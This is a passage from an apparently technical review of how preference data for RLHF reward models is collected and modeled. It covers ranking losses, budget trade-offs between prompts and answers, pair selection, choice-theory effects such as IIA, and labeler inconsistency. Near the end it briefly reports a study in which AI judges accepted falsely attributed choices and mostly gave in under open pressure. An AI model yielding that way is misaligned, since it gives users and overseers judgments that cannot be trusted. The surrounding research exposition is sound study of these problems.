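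LiPO-λ had an advantage, though, because it used the reward model's estimates of how good each answer was, while the losses it beat used only the order. Liu and colleagues also tried it on lists of three answers ranked by people, with only the order available. It won 27.1% of the time, against 25.5% for the all-pairs loss, a difference of two or three of the 155 test prompts.

Zhao and colleagues' method optimizes an approximation of NDCG, a measure from web search that gives most credit for putting the best items near the top. On the small model, it reached 64.3% on prompts from the same collection and 61.6% on AlpacaEval, ahead of both all pairs and Plackett-Luce. But SLiC, a pairwise method that stops pushing two scores apart once the gap is wide enough, came close on AlpacaEval, with 61.0%. That suggests the shape of the loss can matter as much as whether it handles pairs or whole lists.

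In the same study, training on all the pairs in each list, instead of only the best against the worst, raised the small model's win rate from 60.8% to 63.8% on prompts from the training collection. On AlpacaEval, which uses other prompts, the win rate fell from 58.0% to 57.2%. The extra pairs may have mostly taught preferences specific to the training collection, but the evidence is weak. The drop is well within the margin of error for 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval while a different model judged the other test.

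Haldar and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, but compared only listwise methods there. Plackett-Luce training gave win rates of 49% to 69% over the untrained base models, while one version of their new method gave 55% to 95%. The choice of listwise loss can therefore matter a great deal on outside prompts, but these results don't show whether pairwise training would have done worse.

Whichever loss the developer chooses, the guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove for the estimated weights covers only features that differ between answers to the same prompt. Even precise estimates can lead to bad choices. They construct a case with four possible answers where choosing the highest-scoring one falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because a rarely compared answer can get too high a score by chance, so they propose lowering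 the scores of answers that the data cover poorly.

For the headache question, a listwise loss might give a better estimate of how much the labeler values warnings relative to a direct answer. That estimate will also help with a landlord dispute if warnings matter just as much there, but the ranking of headache answers contains no information about whether they do. To find out what people want in a landlord dispute, a developer has to collect judgments about such disputes. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend easily to rankings of answers to different prompts, so the mathematics doesn't require every answer in a list to address the same question.

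## With a fixed budget, is it better to rank more answers or to ask more questions?

Suppose a developer can pay for 3,600 judgments. They could collect nine judgments on each of 400 prompts, or two on each of 1,800, which leaves room for a wider range of topics, such as landlord disputes as well as headaches. The better plan depends on how much the judgments on one prompt repeat each other and how much each new prompt costs.

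### What nine judgments on one prompt are worth

A pollster learns less from interviewing nine people in one household than from interviewing one person in each of nine households, because people who live together tend to agree. Statisticians call the first method clustered sampling. The comparison is a simple model of the developer's choice between ranking more answers to each question and asking more questions.

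Say the developer wants to estimate how often people prefer the more cautious of two answers, averaged over all the prompts that users send. Let σ² be the variance of one judgment and ρ the correlation between two judgments on the same prompt, and assume that judgments on different prompts are unrelated. The sum of m judgments on one prompt then has variance mσ² + m(m−1)ρσ². The first term is what independent judgments would give. The second arises because judgments on the same prompt tend to miss in the same direction. Dividing the total by mσ² gives the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the final average:

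1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2 and each prompt gets two judgments, the factor is 1.2, so 3,600 judgments are equivalent to 3,000 independent ones. With nine judgments per prompt, the factor is 2.6, and the same 3,600 are equivalent to about 1,385. A single prompt can never provide the equivalent of more than 1/ρ independent judgments, which is five here, however many judgments the developer adds to it.

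The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. If people wanted the same amount of caution everywhere, the developer would learn nothing from knowing the prompt, ρ would be 0, and clustering would lose no information. If people want warnings about medicines but find them irritating in a poem, ρ is higher and the developer learns less about other prompts from each one. So spreading judgments over many prompts matters most for preferences that depend on the prompt.

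So far every judgment has cost the same. In practice a labeler has to read each new prompt before judging anything, which was OpenAI's reason for long rankings. If a new prompt costs C and each further answer costs c, the best number of judgments per prompt is

m = √( (C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If a new prompt costs four times as much as a new answer and ρ is still 0.2, this comes to √(4 × 0.8/0.2) = 4. The table shows what a budget of 3,600 units buys when a prompt costs four units and an answer costs one:

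| Judgments per prompt | Prompts | Total judgments | Worth in independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 450 | 1,800 | 1,125 |
| 9 | 277 | 2,493 | 959 |

Ranking two answers per question and ranking nine both come within 15% of the best plan, so a developer with these costs doesn't lose much by guessing wrong. Real costs vary a lot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. But those are totals per pair, and the formula requires the cost of the prompt separately.

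The formula is only a guide to training a reward model, because it applies to estimating an average. A reward model has to learn how scores depend on the prompt and the answer, which is much harder, and a ranking contains no information unless it includes at least two answers.

The clustering formula applies more directly to reinforcement learning, where each update to the language model is an average over a batch of answers. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) split the variance of that update into a part from differences between answers to the same prompt and a part from differences between prompts. For a fixed total number of answers, the second part grows in proportion to the number of answers per prompt, as in the clustering formula, so the variance is lowest with one answer per prompt. They checked this on a 7-billion-parameter model by comparing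 one answer to each of B prompts with eight answers to each of B/8 prompts. Eight answers per prompt gave the higher variance, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematics.

The tasks had checkable results, so no one ranked the answers. Choi and colleagues used the same precomputed baseline for both designs, subtracting it from each answer's reward. Developers who use the average reward for a prompt as the baseline need to sample several answers to each prompt to estimate it.

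According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a developer should spend the budget on more prompts if every answer takes the same computation to generate. If each new prompt takes extra computation to process, the best number of answers per prompt rises with the relative computation a prompt needs, but more slowly. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares 64 answers per prompt with five on school mathematics problems. The model improved faster per training example with 64, but faster early on per unit of computation with five, and both runs reached similar peaks. A developer short of prompts could therefore reasonably choose more answers per prompt, and one short of computing power could choose fewer.

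### Twelve thousand prompts or twenty-four thousand

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of this choice for language models, though it used models that are now very old. The researchers started from HH-RLHF, a public collection of dialogues in which people had chosen between two answers, and had two other language models, Curie and Alpaca, write extra answers. A reward model then scored all the answers and ranked them again.

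They compared three ways to use 48,000 scored answers, and trained language models on each with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the top-ranked answer and ignores the rest. Preference ranking optimization (PRO) also uses the rest of the ranking, with a loss similar to Plackett-Luce. A second reward model scored the results on test prompts from the same collection:

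| Model and method | 24,000 prompts, 2 answers | 16,000 prompts, 3 answers | 12,000 prompts, 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, SFT | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, SFT | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |

Using fewer prompts with longer rankings gave better results in every row. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an eighth of the data, four answers again did better than two in all four rows. GPT-4's comparisons of LLaMA-7B's answers put the models in the same order. Each LLaMA-7B figure comes from one training run, and each OPT-1.3B figure comes from three.

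Song and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs few prompts to bring out behavior it is already capable of, while extra answers make the training signal clearer. Their other results fit this to some degree. Doubling the prompts raised OPT-1.3B's score with PRO by 2.49 points when starting from 1,500 prompts with two answers each, but by only 1.00 when starting from 12,000, so the value of a new prompt depends on how many the developer already has. Doubling the answers instead raised the score more in both cases, by 4.64 and 2.52 points.

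The value of a new prompt also depends on how much it differs from the existing ones. The researchers built a measure of prompt diversity from the share of distinct word pairs and the square root of the number of prompts, and scores rose roughly in line with it. Adding 6,000 prompts chosen for low overlap with existing ones, instead of 6,000 random ones, raised scores slightly in five of six settings. A set of 24,000 prompts from one collection of dialogues may contain far fewer distinct questions.

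The main result has several problems as evidence about ranking. The first is that the budgets were equal only in the number of answers scored. The long rankings gave 72,000 pairs against 24,000, and even after allowing for overlap they were worth up to roughly 46,000 separate judgments. Equal numbers of answers mean equal work for a reward model that scores answers one at a time, but not for a person, who has to compare them. Sorting four answers can take five comparisons, while sorting two takes one.

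Longer lists also have better top answers. SFT doesn't use the order below first place, yet switching to four answers improved it by 1.50 points on LLaMA-7B, compared with 2.34 for PRO. On OPT-1.3B, SFT gained 2.43 points, more than PRO's 1.52. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the model a better example to copy rather than from the comparisons, especially since the added answers came from different models. That would still be a good reason to collect more answers.

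The reward model that ranked the training answers and the one that graded the results both came from OpenAssistant, so they may share biases that a language model could learn to match to score higher.

### The same choice in search engines

Search engineers faced this choice well before anyone trained chatbots on rankings. In their datasets, people judge how relevant each document is to a query, which takes the place of the prompt. Engineers call a dataset deep if it has many judgments for each of a few queries, and shallow if it has a few judgments for each of many queries.

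Yilmaz and Robertson (2009), in *Deep versus shallow judgments in learning to rank*, found that shallow judgments, which cover more queries with fewer documents judged for each, were the better use of a fixed budget. *Learning to Rank with Incomplete Relevance Judgments*, a longer account of the work, describes the experiment. The data came from a commercial search engine, with 2,000 training queries and about 350 judged documents for each. The researchers reduced the training set by keeping either a given percentage of the queries with all their documents, or all the queries with the same percentage of their documents. Keeping all the queries gave better rankings on 2,000 test queries, with two training algorithms and two measures of quality.

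The researchers add that this holds only up to a limit. On a smaller collection of 150 queries, the number of judged documents could fall to 2% of the original, about 34 per query, before rankings tended to get significantly worse. To go below 2%, the researchers had to draw documents from fewer search systems, so the remaining documents were probably also less varied. Answers sampled from a single language model might lack variety too.

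*Impact of Shallow vs. Deep Relevance Judgments on BERT-based Reranking Models* (Iturra-Bocaz, Vo and Galuščáková, 2025) repeated the comparison with a neural network. The team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 5,000 examples from MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries. Half of the examples were relevant passages. BERT then reordered the ten passages that BM25, an older keyword method, had found for each test query. Trained on 2,500 queries with two passages each, BERT scored 0.2201 on a measure that rewards placing relevant passages near the top. Trained on 50 queries with 100 passages each, it scored 0.1145. BM25's original order scored 0.1793, so reordering by the model trained on 50 queries made the results worse.

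Even 500 queries with two passages each, a fifth of the data, scored 0.1993 and beat BM25. Extra irrelevant passages, which the team could collect automatically, helped the deep set a good deal. With eight irrelevant passages for each relevant one, its score reached 0.1704, still below BM25.

A second version of the collection let the team try intermediate designs, each with 10,000 examples:

| Queries | Passages per query | Score |
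|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 0.0420 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0443 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.0674 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.0699 |

BM25 scored 0.0642 here. Almost all of the difference is between 100 queries and 2,500. Moving from four passages per query to two added little, so these results are much stronger evidence against ranking very many passages per query than against ranking four.

The comparison may also make the shallow sets look better than they are, because their queries came from the same source as the test queries, while the deep queries came from a separate evaluation campaign. On a third collection, LongEval, a set of 754 queries with two documents each did better than 45 queries with 50 each but worse than 31 queries with 100 each, though that last set had twice as many examples as the shallow one. None of the three beat BM25.

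In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of queries and the number of labels per query for a system that finds passages instead of reordering them. A language model had labeled the relevant passages in MS MARCO. The team kept the total number of labels fixed and measured how near the top the first relevant passage appeared, on a scale where 100 means always first. Training with one label for every query scored 29.83, two for half the queries 29.50, three for a third 27.81, and four for a quarter 26.57. Four labels for every query, which took four times the budget, scored 30.57.

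Going from one label per query to two labels on half as many queries hurts performance very little. If starting a new query takes more effort than labeling another passage, the second option could easily be the better use of the budget. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the costs of adding queries and adding labels may differ in practice. They recommend covering more queries when labels are expensive, as with human labeling, and increasing both queries and labels per query when a language model can label cheaply.

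The number of prompts may help explain why longer rankings won for Song and colleagues when breadth usually won in search. Fifty queries are few enough for a network to memorize, while the smallest chatbot dataset had 1,500 prompts. But this can't easily explain the results of Wang and colleagues, since MS MARCO has about 500,000 training queries and even a quarter of them should be plenty.

Each extra label in that experiment marked another relevant passage, usually a less relevant one than the last, so it largely repeated the information in the first label. An extra answer in a ranking, by contrast, adds a comparison with every other answer, and in the chatbot experiment it could also give the model a better example to copy. The number of comparisons isn't decisive by itself, because one algorithm in the earlier search work also trained on pairs of documents and still did better with more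 queries.

Search queries also probably overlap less in topic than prompts from a single collection of dialogues, because people search for almost anything. Judgments on one query should therefore be less informative about other queries, which raises ρ in the clustering formula and makes asking more questions more valuable. A developer whose chatbot has to handle questions about medicines, landlords and code arguably has a problem more like the search engine's than the HH-RLHF experiment's.

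None of these studies answers this question for human rankings of chatbot answers. Answering it would require an experiment in which people rank the answers, labeling time stays fixed, and the test includes kinds of prompts not seen in training.

### Building a test set on a budget

Developers also have to decide how to allocate judgments when testing a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examines which test sets best predict the results of training a language model against the reward model.

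They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as flawed substitutes. For each pairing, they measured the substitute's accuracy on a test set, then optimized a language model against the substitute and measured how much of the possible improvement the language model missed. They did this both with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

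When the total number of answers was fixed, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. The team then measured the budget in comparisons, which is closer to what a developer pays people for. Simulated annotators, who made random mistakes, sorted the answers by comparing two at a time. More answers per prompt still helped predict the results of best-of-n sampling, but the gains faded quickly when the budget was small. There was no significant advantage for PPO.

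A plausible reason is that best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, so a test made of long rankings closely resembles the task. PPO updates one set of weights using many prompts at once, and errors on one kind of prompt can affect behavior on another. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues reworded a growing share of the test prompts, accuracy became steadily worse at predicting PPO results, while best-of-n predictions suffered less. All the preferences in the experiment came from reward models, so it is uncertain how far this applies to human judgments.

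### Answers that share a beginning

Besides choosing how many prompts and answers to use, researchers can choose how the answers relate to each other. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write answers as a tree. The model writes an opening, continues it in several ways, and then branches again. The prompt is the root, and each path from root to tip is a complete answer. Two answers to the headache question might both begin by saying that most healthy adults can take ibuprofen, after which one lists the exceptions and the other gives a dose.

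The team compared this with ordinary sampling, where the model writes each answer from scratch. Each dataset had about 20,000 pairs, labeled by GPT-4. They trained a reward model on each dataset, used PPO to train language models against the reward models, and had GPT-4 judge the results on held-out prompts. The model trained with the tree data won 74% of comparisons on dialogue, 63% on school mathematics and 58% on summarizing conversations, for an average of 65%.

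Answers with a shared opening are more alike, which makes the difference between them easier to estimate. If two quantities each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1−ρ), which falls as ρ rises. The clustering formula might suggest that similar answers add less, but it applies to estimating an average, where correlation is harmful. Two headache answers with the same opening differ only in what follows, so a preference between them must be about the warnings or the dose. With independent answers, the labeler might have been reacting to the tone of the first sentence. This explanation is an inference from the design, and the experiment didn't test it separately.

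Labelers could also read less by skipping the opening that two answers share. This would shorten the text they read by about a fifth on average, but hardly at all for the conversation summaries. GPT-4 did the labeling here, so the saving in human time is an estimate.

The theory behind the method is less one-sided than the win rates. Qiu and colleagues derive how uncertain a reward model's comparisons should be under each design as the data grow. Trees do better when the possible answers are highly diverse and preference data are limited. Independent answers do better when the reward model can already infer a lot from similar answers, and the two designs are equivalent in the remaining cases. The derivation considers a single fixed prompt for simplicity, so it does not directly address how many prompts to collect.

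### Labeling only some of the pairs

Generating answers now costs far less than paying people to judge them, so a developer can sample many answers to a prompt and send only the most useful pair to a labeler. This leaves money for other prompts.

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove that, with enough data and under some simplifying assumptions, the choice of pairs in DPO training affects the final language model through one quantity. Roughly, this quantity measures how well the labeled comparisons determine the parts of the model that matter most for its answers. Comparing two near-identical answers adds almost nothing to it. In simulations, choosing pairs to optimize this quantity worked much better than comparing the answers the model was most likely to write.

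They then tried the method on film reviews with 175 labels. In one test they picked one pair from the eight answers to each of 175 prompts. In another they picked 175 of 1,000 prompts that had two answers each. Both times the trained model made a better trade-off between positive sentiment, which was the goal, and staying close to the original model than one trained on arbitrary pairs. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, they selected 50% or 60% of about 160,000 existing pairs, and GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting model's answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

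This method picks the pairs before anyone judges them, so it avoids the bias that comes from keeping only the best and worst answers of a finished ranking.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) chooses pairs for training a reward model in several rounds, using the current reward model to select each new batch. The value it assigns to a comparison depends on how much the two answers differ in their features and on how uncertain the result is. It measures uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. This equals 0.25 when the answers are evenly matched but only about 0.05 when one has a 95% chance of winning. A full ranking of nine answers includes many such lopsided pairs.

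They also found that labeling became significantly more efficient when the method could pair answers to different prompts. Like the other methods for choosing pairs, theirs assumes that a labeler's preference between two answers doesn't depend on what else is on the screen.

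## Do people rank answers by settled values or by what stands beside them?

A labeler may rank answer A above answer B partly because of answers C and D. If so, the ranking reflects both the labeler's values and the other answers on the screen, and a reward model trained on it will carry both influences over to prompts where those other answers are absent. Psychologists and economists were studying this problem long before people began ranking chatbot answers.

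### The red bus and the blue bus

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out the simplest assumption about choice in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Luce's choice axiom says that the chance of picking x from a set S equals the chance of picking something from a smaller group R within S, times the chance of picking x when only R is on offer. For any two options x and y in R, it follows that

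P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from R) / P(y from R)

This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and the Plackett-Luce model takes it for granted at every step of a ranking.

In the standard counterexample to IIA, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, so the odds of car to red bus are 1 to 1. A second company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Most plausibly, the drivers keep driving and the bus riders split evenly between the buses, which gives 50%, 25% and 25% and changes the odds of car to red bus to 2 to 1. IIA requires those odds to stay at 1 to 1. Since the two buses are equally good, each option would then get a third of the commuters, and a sixth of all commuters would have to stop driving when the blue bus was added.

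Every commuter in this story has stable values. The drivers always prefer the car, and the riders always prefer a bus of either color. IIA fails because the commuters have different tastes, so a failure of IIA doesn't show that anyone's preferences depend on what else is available.

A weaker condition, regularity, is better for detecting that. Under regularity, adding an option can never raise the share of people who choose an existing one. Any population in which each person has a fixed ranking satisfies this condition, however much the rankings differ. If an existing option's share does rise, the new option must have changed how somebody judged the others.

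The first of three relevant effects from the study of consumer choice is the similarity effect, which the psychologist Amos Tversky described in "Elimination by Aspects" (1972). A new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles, as the blue bus does. This violates IIA but not regularity.

The attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982, breaks both. They added an option that was clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. Few people chose the added option, but a larger share chose the option that was clearly better than it. For the headache question, the added option could be a copy of answer A with one of the warnings missing. It would be clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, which gives a dose and no warnings. An attraction effect would lead more labelers to rank A above B.

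Simonson (1989) described the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. An answer of moderate length might therefore do better against a short one if a very long one is also shown. Simonson also found that attraction and compromise effects tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choices to others, as some labeling tasks require.

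Much of this may not apply to written answers. In "The Limits of Attraction" (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued that the attraction effect may be restricted to artificial descriptions that give every quality as a number, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2. The effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room's quality from a photograph. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect should be expected only when people notice that one option beats another and don't already have a strong preference.

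The first condition is usually hard to meet with prose, because a labeler has to read two long answers closely to notice that they are identical except for a warning missing from one. Attraction effects are therefore probably weak when people rank answers by overall impression. They could become stronger if labelers first graded each answer numerically for accuracy, tone and safety, and then ranked the answers from those grades. The similarity effect doesn't depend on these conditions, because differences in taste are enough to produce it.

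### One answer at a time

Users usually see one answer, while labelers see several. Christopher Hsee tested a similar difference in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one would pay $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

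Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a cover is torn. When people see both dictionaries together, they can easily judge the number of entries and give it more weight than the torn cover.

A reader who sees only one answer may not notice that it lacks warnings, but will notice a spelling mistake. The missing warnings become obvious next to an answer that includes them. Here the comparison improves the reader's judgment, since the warnings matter more than the spelling. So other answers don't always distort a labeler's judgment, and a labeler with more answers to compare may understand the question better.

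Comparison can also exaggerate the importance of a difference. Hsee and Zhang argued in 2004 that people comparing options side by side overestimate how much the differences between them will matter later, when they experience only one. A labeler might consistently prefer the slightly warmer of two replies about a tax form, though no user would notice the difference. A reward model trained on such rankings learns how much each quality matters in a comparison, which may differ from how much it matters to someone reading a single answer.

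### The bottom of a long ranking

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that a labeler ranking nine answers makes the last choice by the same standard and with the same care as the first. Market researchers began to question this assumption when they started collecting rankings to save money on surveys.

Chapman and Staelin (1982) showed how to break, or "explode", a ranking into a series of choices, so that one respondent provides as much information as several would. They warned that the lower choices may be less reliable, and proposed tests for how many ranks to use before the extra data do more harm than good. Hausman and Ruud (1987) developed further tests and a model in which the amount of noise can vary by rank. Their results fit the idea that people take less care over the options they like least.

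Suppose a labeler ranks three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the labeler takes equal care throughout, the middle answer beats the bottom one 73% of the time once the top answer has been removed. If the labeler is tired by then and the gap has only half its usual influence, the middle answer wins 62% of the time. A model that assumes equal care would then estimate the gap as 0.5 instead of 1. Allowing for more noise at lower ranks can correct the estimate, provided the labeler is still judging by the same standard.

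People may also change their standard partway through a ranking, for example by picking the best answer for its helpfulness and then sorting the rest by how annoying they are. Scores that fit the top choices would then be wrong for the lower ones, and adjusting for noise would not fix the mismatch.

This matters more for chatbot answers than for most consumer goods, where few people care which product comes eighth and which ninth. In the headache example, the last choice is between refusing to help and advising a dangerous extra dose, and a developer needs a careful judgment there. Splitting rankings into pairs also gives the lower ranks a lot of weight, because 28 of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine don't include the top answer.

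### How the popular style can lose

The similarity effect can reverse a majority preference even if every labeler ranks carefully. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example similar to the one with the buses.

Suppose 60% of labelers prefer informative answers and 40% prefer concise ones, and nobody minds which answer they get within their preferred style. Each labeler sees two informative answers and one concise answer, and picks a favorite. The concise answer gets 40% of the choices. The informative answers split the other 60%, so each gets 30%. A reward model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) must score the concise answer higher than each informative one, by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, to match these shares. If labelers had seen one answer in each style, the informative one would have won 60% of the time and scored higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

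In general, a style loses if the share of people who prefer it is smaller than its average share of the answers in lists that contain both styles. If a language model writes in the popular style 80% of the time, then by the formula of Xu and colleagues, that style needs the support of more than 66% of labelers to win with lists of four and about 77% with lists of nine, but only a majority with pairs. A language model that already favors the style most people prefer therefore makes the problem worse, because its popular answers compete with each other.

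The researchers also tested this on a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The only prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the labelers, with instructions that led it to choose the informative style about 70% of the time. After training on 800 choices between one concise and one informative answer, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of 1,000 test pairs. When it was trained on 800 choices from lists with one concise answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%.

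The experiment covers only one prompt and simulated labelers, though the team reports similar results for other prompts. It also used lists from which the labeler picked a single favorite. A full ranking contains more information, and how a developer uses it makes a large difference. Suppose the same 60% and 40% of labelers rank all three answers, and put the two informative ones in random order relative to each other. The fitted scores then come out as follows:

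| Use of the ranking | Lead of the informative style | Support that style needs to come out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top choice | −0.29 | more than 67% |
| Split into all pairs | 0.41 | more than 50% |
| Fit the whole order with Plackett-Luce | 0.69 | more than 44% |

Only splitting the rankings into pairs gives the correct gap. Plackett-Luce gets the order right here but exaggerates the lead, and it would rank a style that 45% of people prefer first just because that style supplied two of the three answers. This is a point in favor of OpenAI's decision to split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs. Most of the experiments comparing listwise with pairwise training could hardly have detected the problem, because their labels came from a single AI model and so didn't reflect a mixture of tastes. Xu and colleagues also suggest splitting as a possible remedy, but warn that it may have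 other flaws.

### Near-copies in the dataset

One such flaw is that near-duplicate answers in the dataset can change the scores that standard training on pairs produces. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that this can happen even with unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. It happens because the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against everything else in the dataset. When people's tastes differ, that average depends on what else the dataset contains.

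Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. 60% prefer romance to art, 65% prefer romance to food, and 80% prefer art to food. If each description's score is its average win rate, romance scores highest at 62.5%, followed by art at 60%. Adding a second description of food, almost identical to the first, raises romance's average to (60 + 65 + 65)/3, or 63.3%, and art's to (40 + 80 + 80)/3, or 66.7%. Art now has the highest score, though nobody's preferences have changed and most people still prefer romance to art.

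The proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that have close neighbors. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. In an example with three answers plotted as points on a square, one corner point has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside it brings the pair's combined weight to 0.42, and the weights of the other two points fall only slightly. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy has almost no effect on scores fitted with these weights.

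They then tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The model also simulated three types of people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance scored highest on the original data, but art scored highest after the team added near-copies. The scores hardly changed when the team used the weights.

The researchers note that this case study doesn't show how common the problem is in practice, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such distinct groups. But dense ranking does seem to make the problem more likely. Nine answers sampled from one language model will often include several that differ only in wording, and a developer who collects them will get more comparisons against whichever kind of answer the model writes most.

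### Do labelers have settled preferences?

Differences in taste between labelers can fully explain the last two examples, so each labeler's own values could still be settled. Three studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that they are.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) uses choice blindness, a method in which experimenters secretly swap a person's choice and see whether the person notices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant had preferred an answer explaining why people associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

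Some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. About 40% showed some awareness of them, and nine described the manipulation afterward without having objected to any. Some explanations also matched the original choice instead of the answer on the page. Wu responds that this makes no difference to training, since a labeler who notices but doesn't object leaves the same wrong label in the data.

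That response depends on an error in the label. On an ordinary labeling platform nobody swaps the choices, and these participants had made their real choices before the swap. They also had to notice the swap from memory, because the page showed only one answer. The experiment is good evidence that people don't hold firmly to judgments about unfamiliar text, and that their written reasons can be unreliable. It doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary. A more direct sign of weak preferences is that participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time.

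Replacing people with AI judges brought other problems. Wu told fifteen language models, most of them now outdated, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was in the conversation and 51.7% when that reasoning was missing. When openly pressured to change their answer, the models gave in at a median rate of 91%.

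Wu also swapped random labels in a standard dataset to see how unstable labels would affect a reward model. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for a small model, while a larger one took 33%. Much of the damage didn't show up in accuracy. With 30% of the labels swapped, the small model still got more than 61% of pairs right. Swapping half the labels leaves no information about preferences, but the small model still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. So where people have no settled preference, a reward model may fall back on a cue like length.

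The second study, *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), argues that many labels don't reflect genuine preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often make up a preference on the spot. The team looked for signs of this in two datasets where people had scored AI answers or the harmfulness of prompts. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

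Such extremes were unusual, but smaller inconsistencies were not. When the same person scored near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other, where the items were less alike. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

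Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether inconsistency might average out over many labels, or whether better statistical models of noise might absorb it. They answer that noise leaning toward "harmless" won't average out. The inconsistencies also persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against the explanation that annotators were just not paying attention. The team concedes that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model, and that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

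Rankings could be steadier than these ratings. The data are scores for single items, and a person who gives "Hello" a 10 one day and a 100 the next may just be using the scale differently. Ranking avoids that problem, but it leaves the prompt offset unknown.

### Close, or just hard to see

The third study, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), considers labelers who do have settled values but limited attention. If labelers split 50–50 between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much worse because of a flaw that takes effort to spot, such as a subtle error in a fluent explanation. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in quality.

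Xing writes the log odds of preferring one answer as η + βΔ, where Δ is the gap in quality that a careful judge would see, β is how much attention the labeler gives to that gap, and η covers habits such as favoring the first answer or a familiar format. The choices reveal only the total, so a large gap that gets little attention looks the same as a small gap that gets a lot. Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't distinguish the two cases.

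The order of the scores can change if β varies between pairs, whereas a constant β only shrinks or stretches all the scores together. Suppose three answers deserve scores of 2, 1 and 0. The best beats each of the others 60% of the time, because its advantages are hard to see. The middle answer beats the worst 88% of the time, because the difference is obvious. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores the best answer about 0.98 above the worst and the middle answer about 1.11 above it. The middle answer ranks first because its large margin over the worst answer outweighs its narrower loss to the best.

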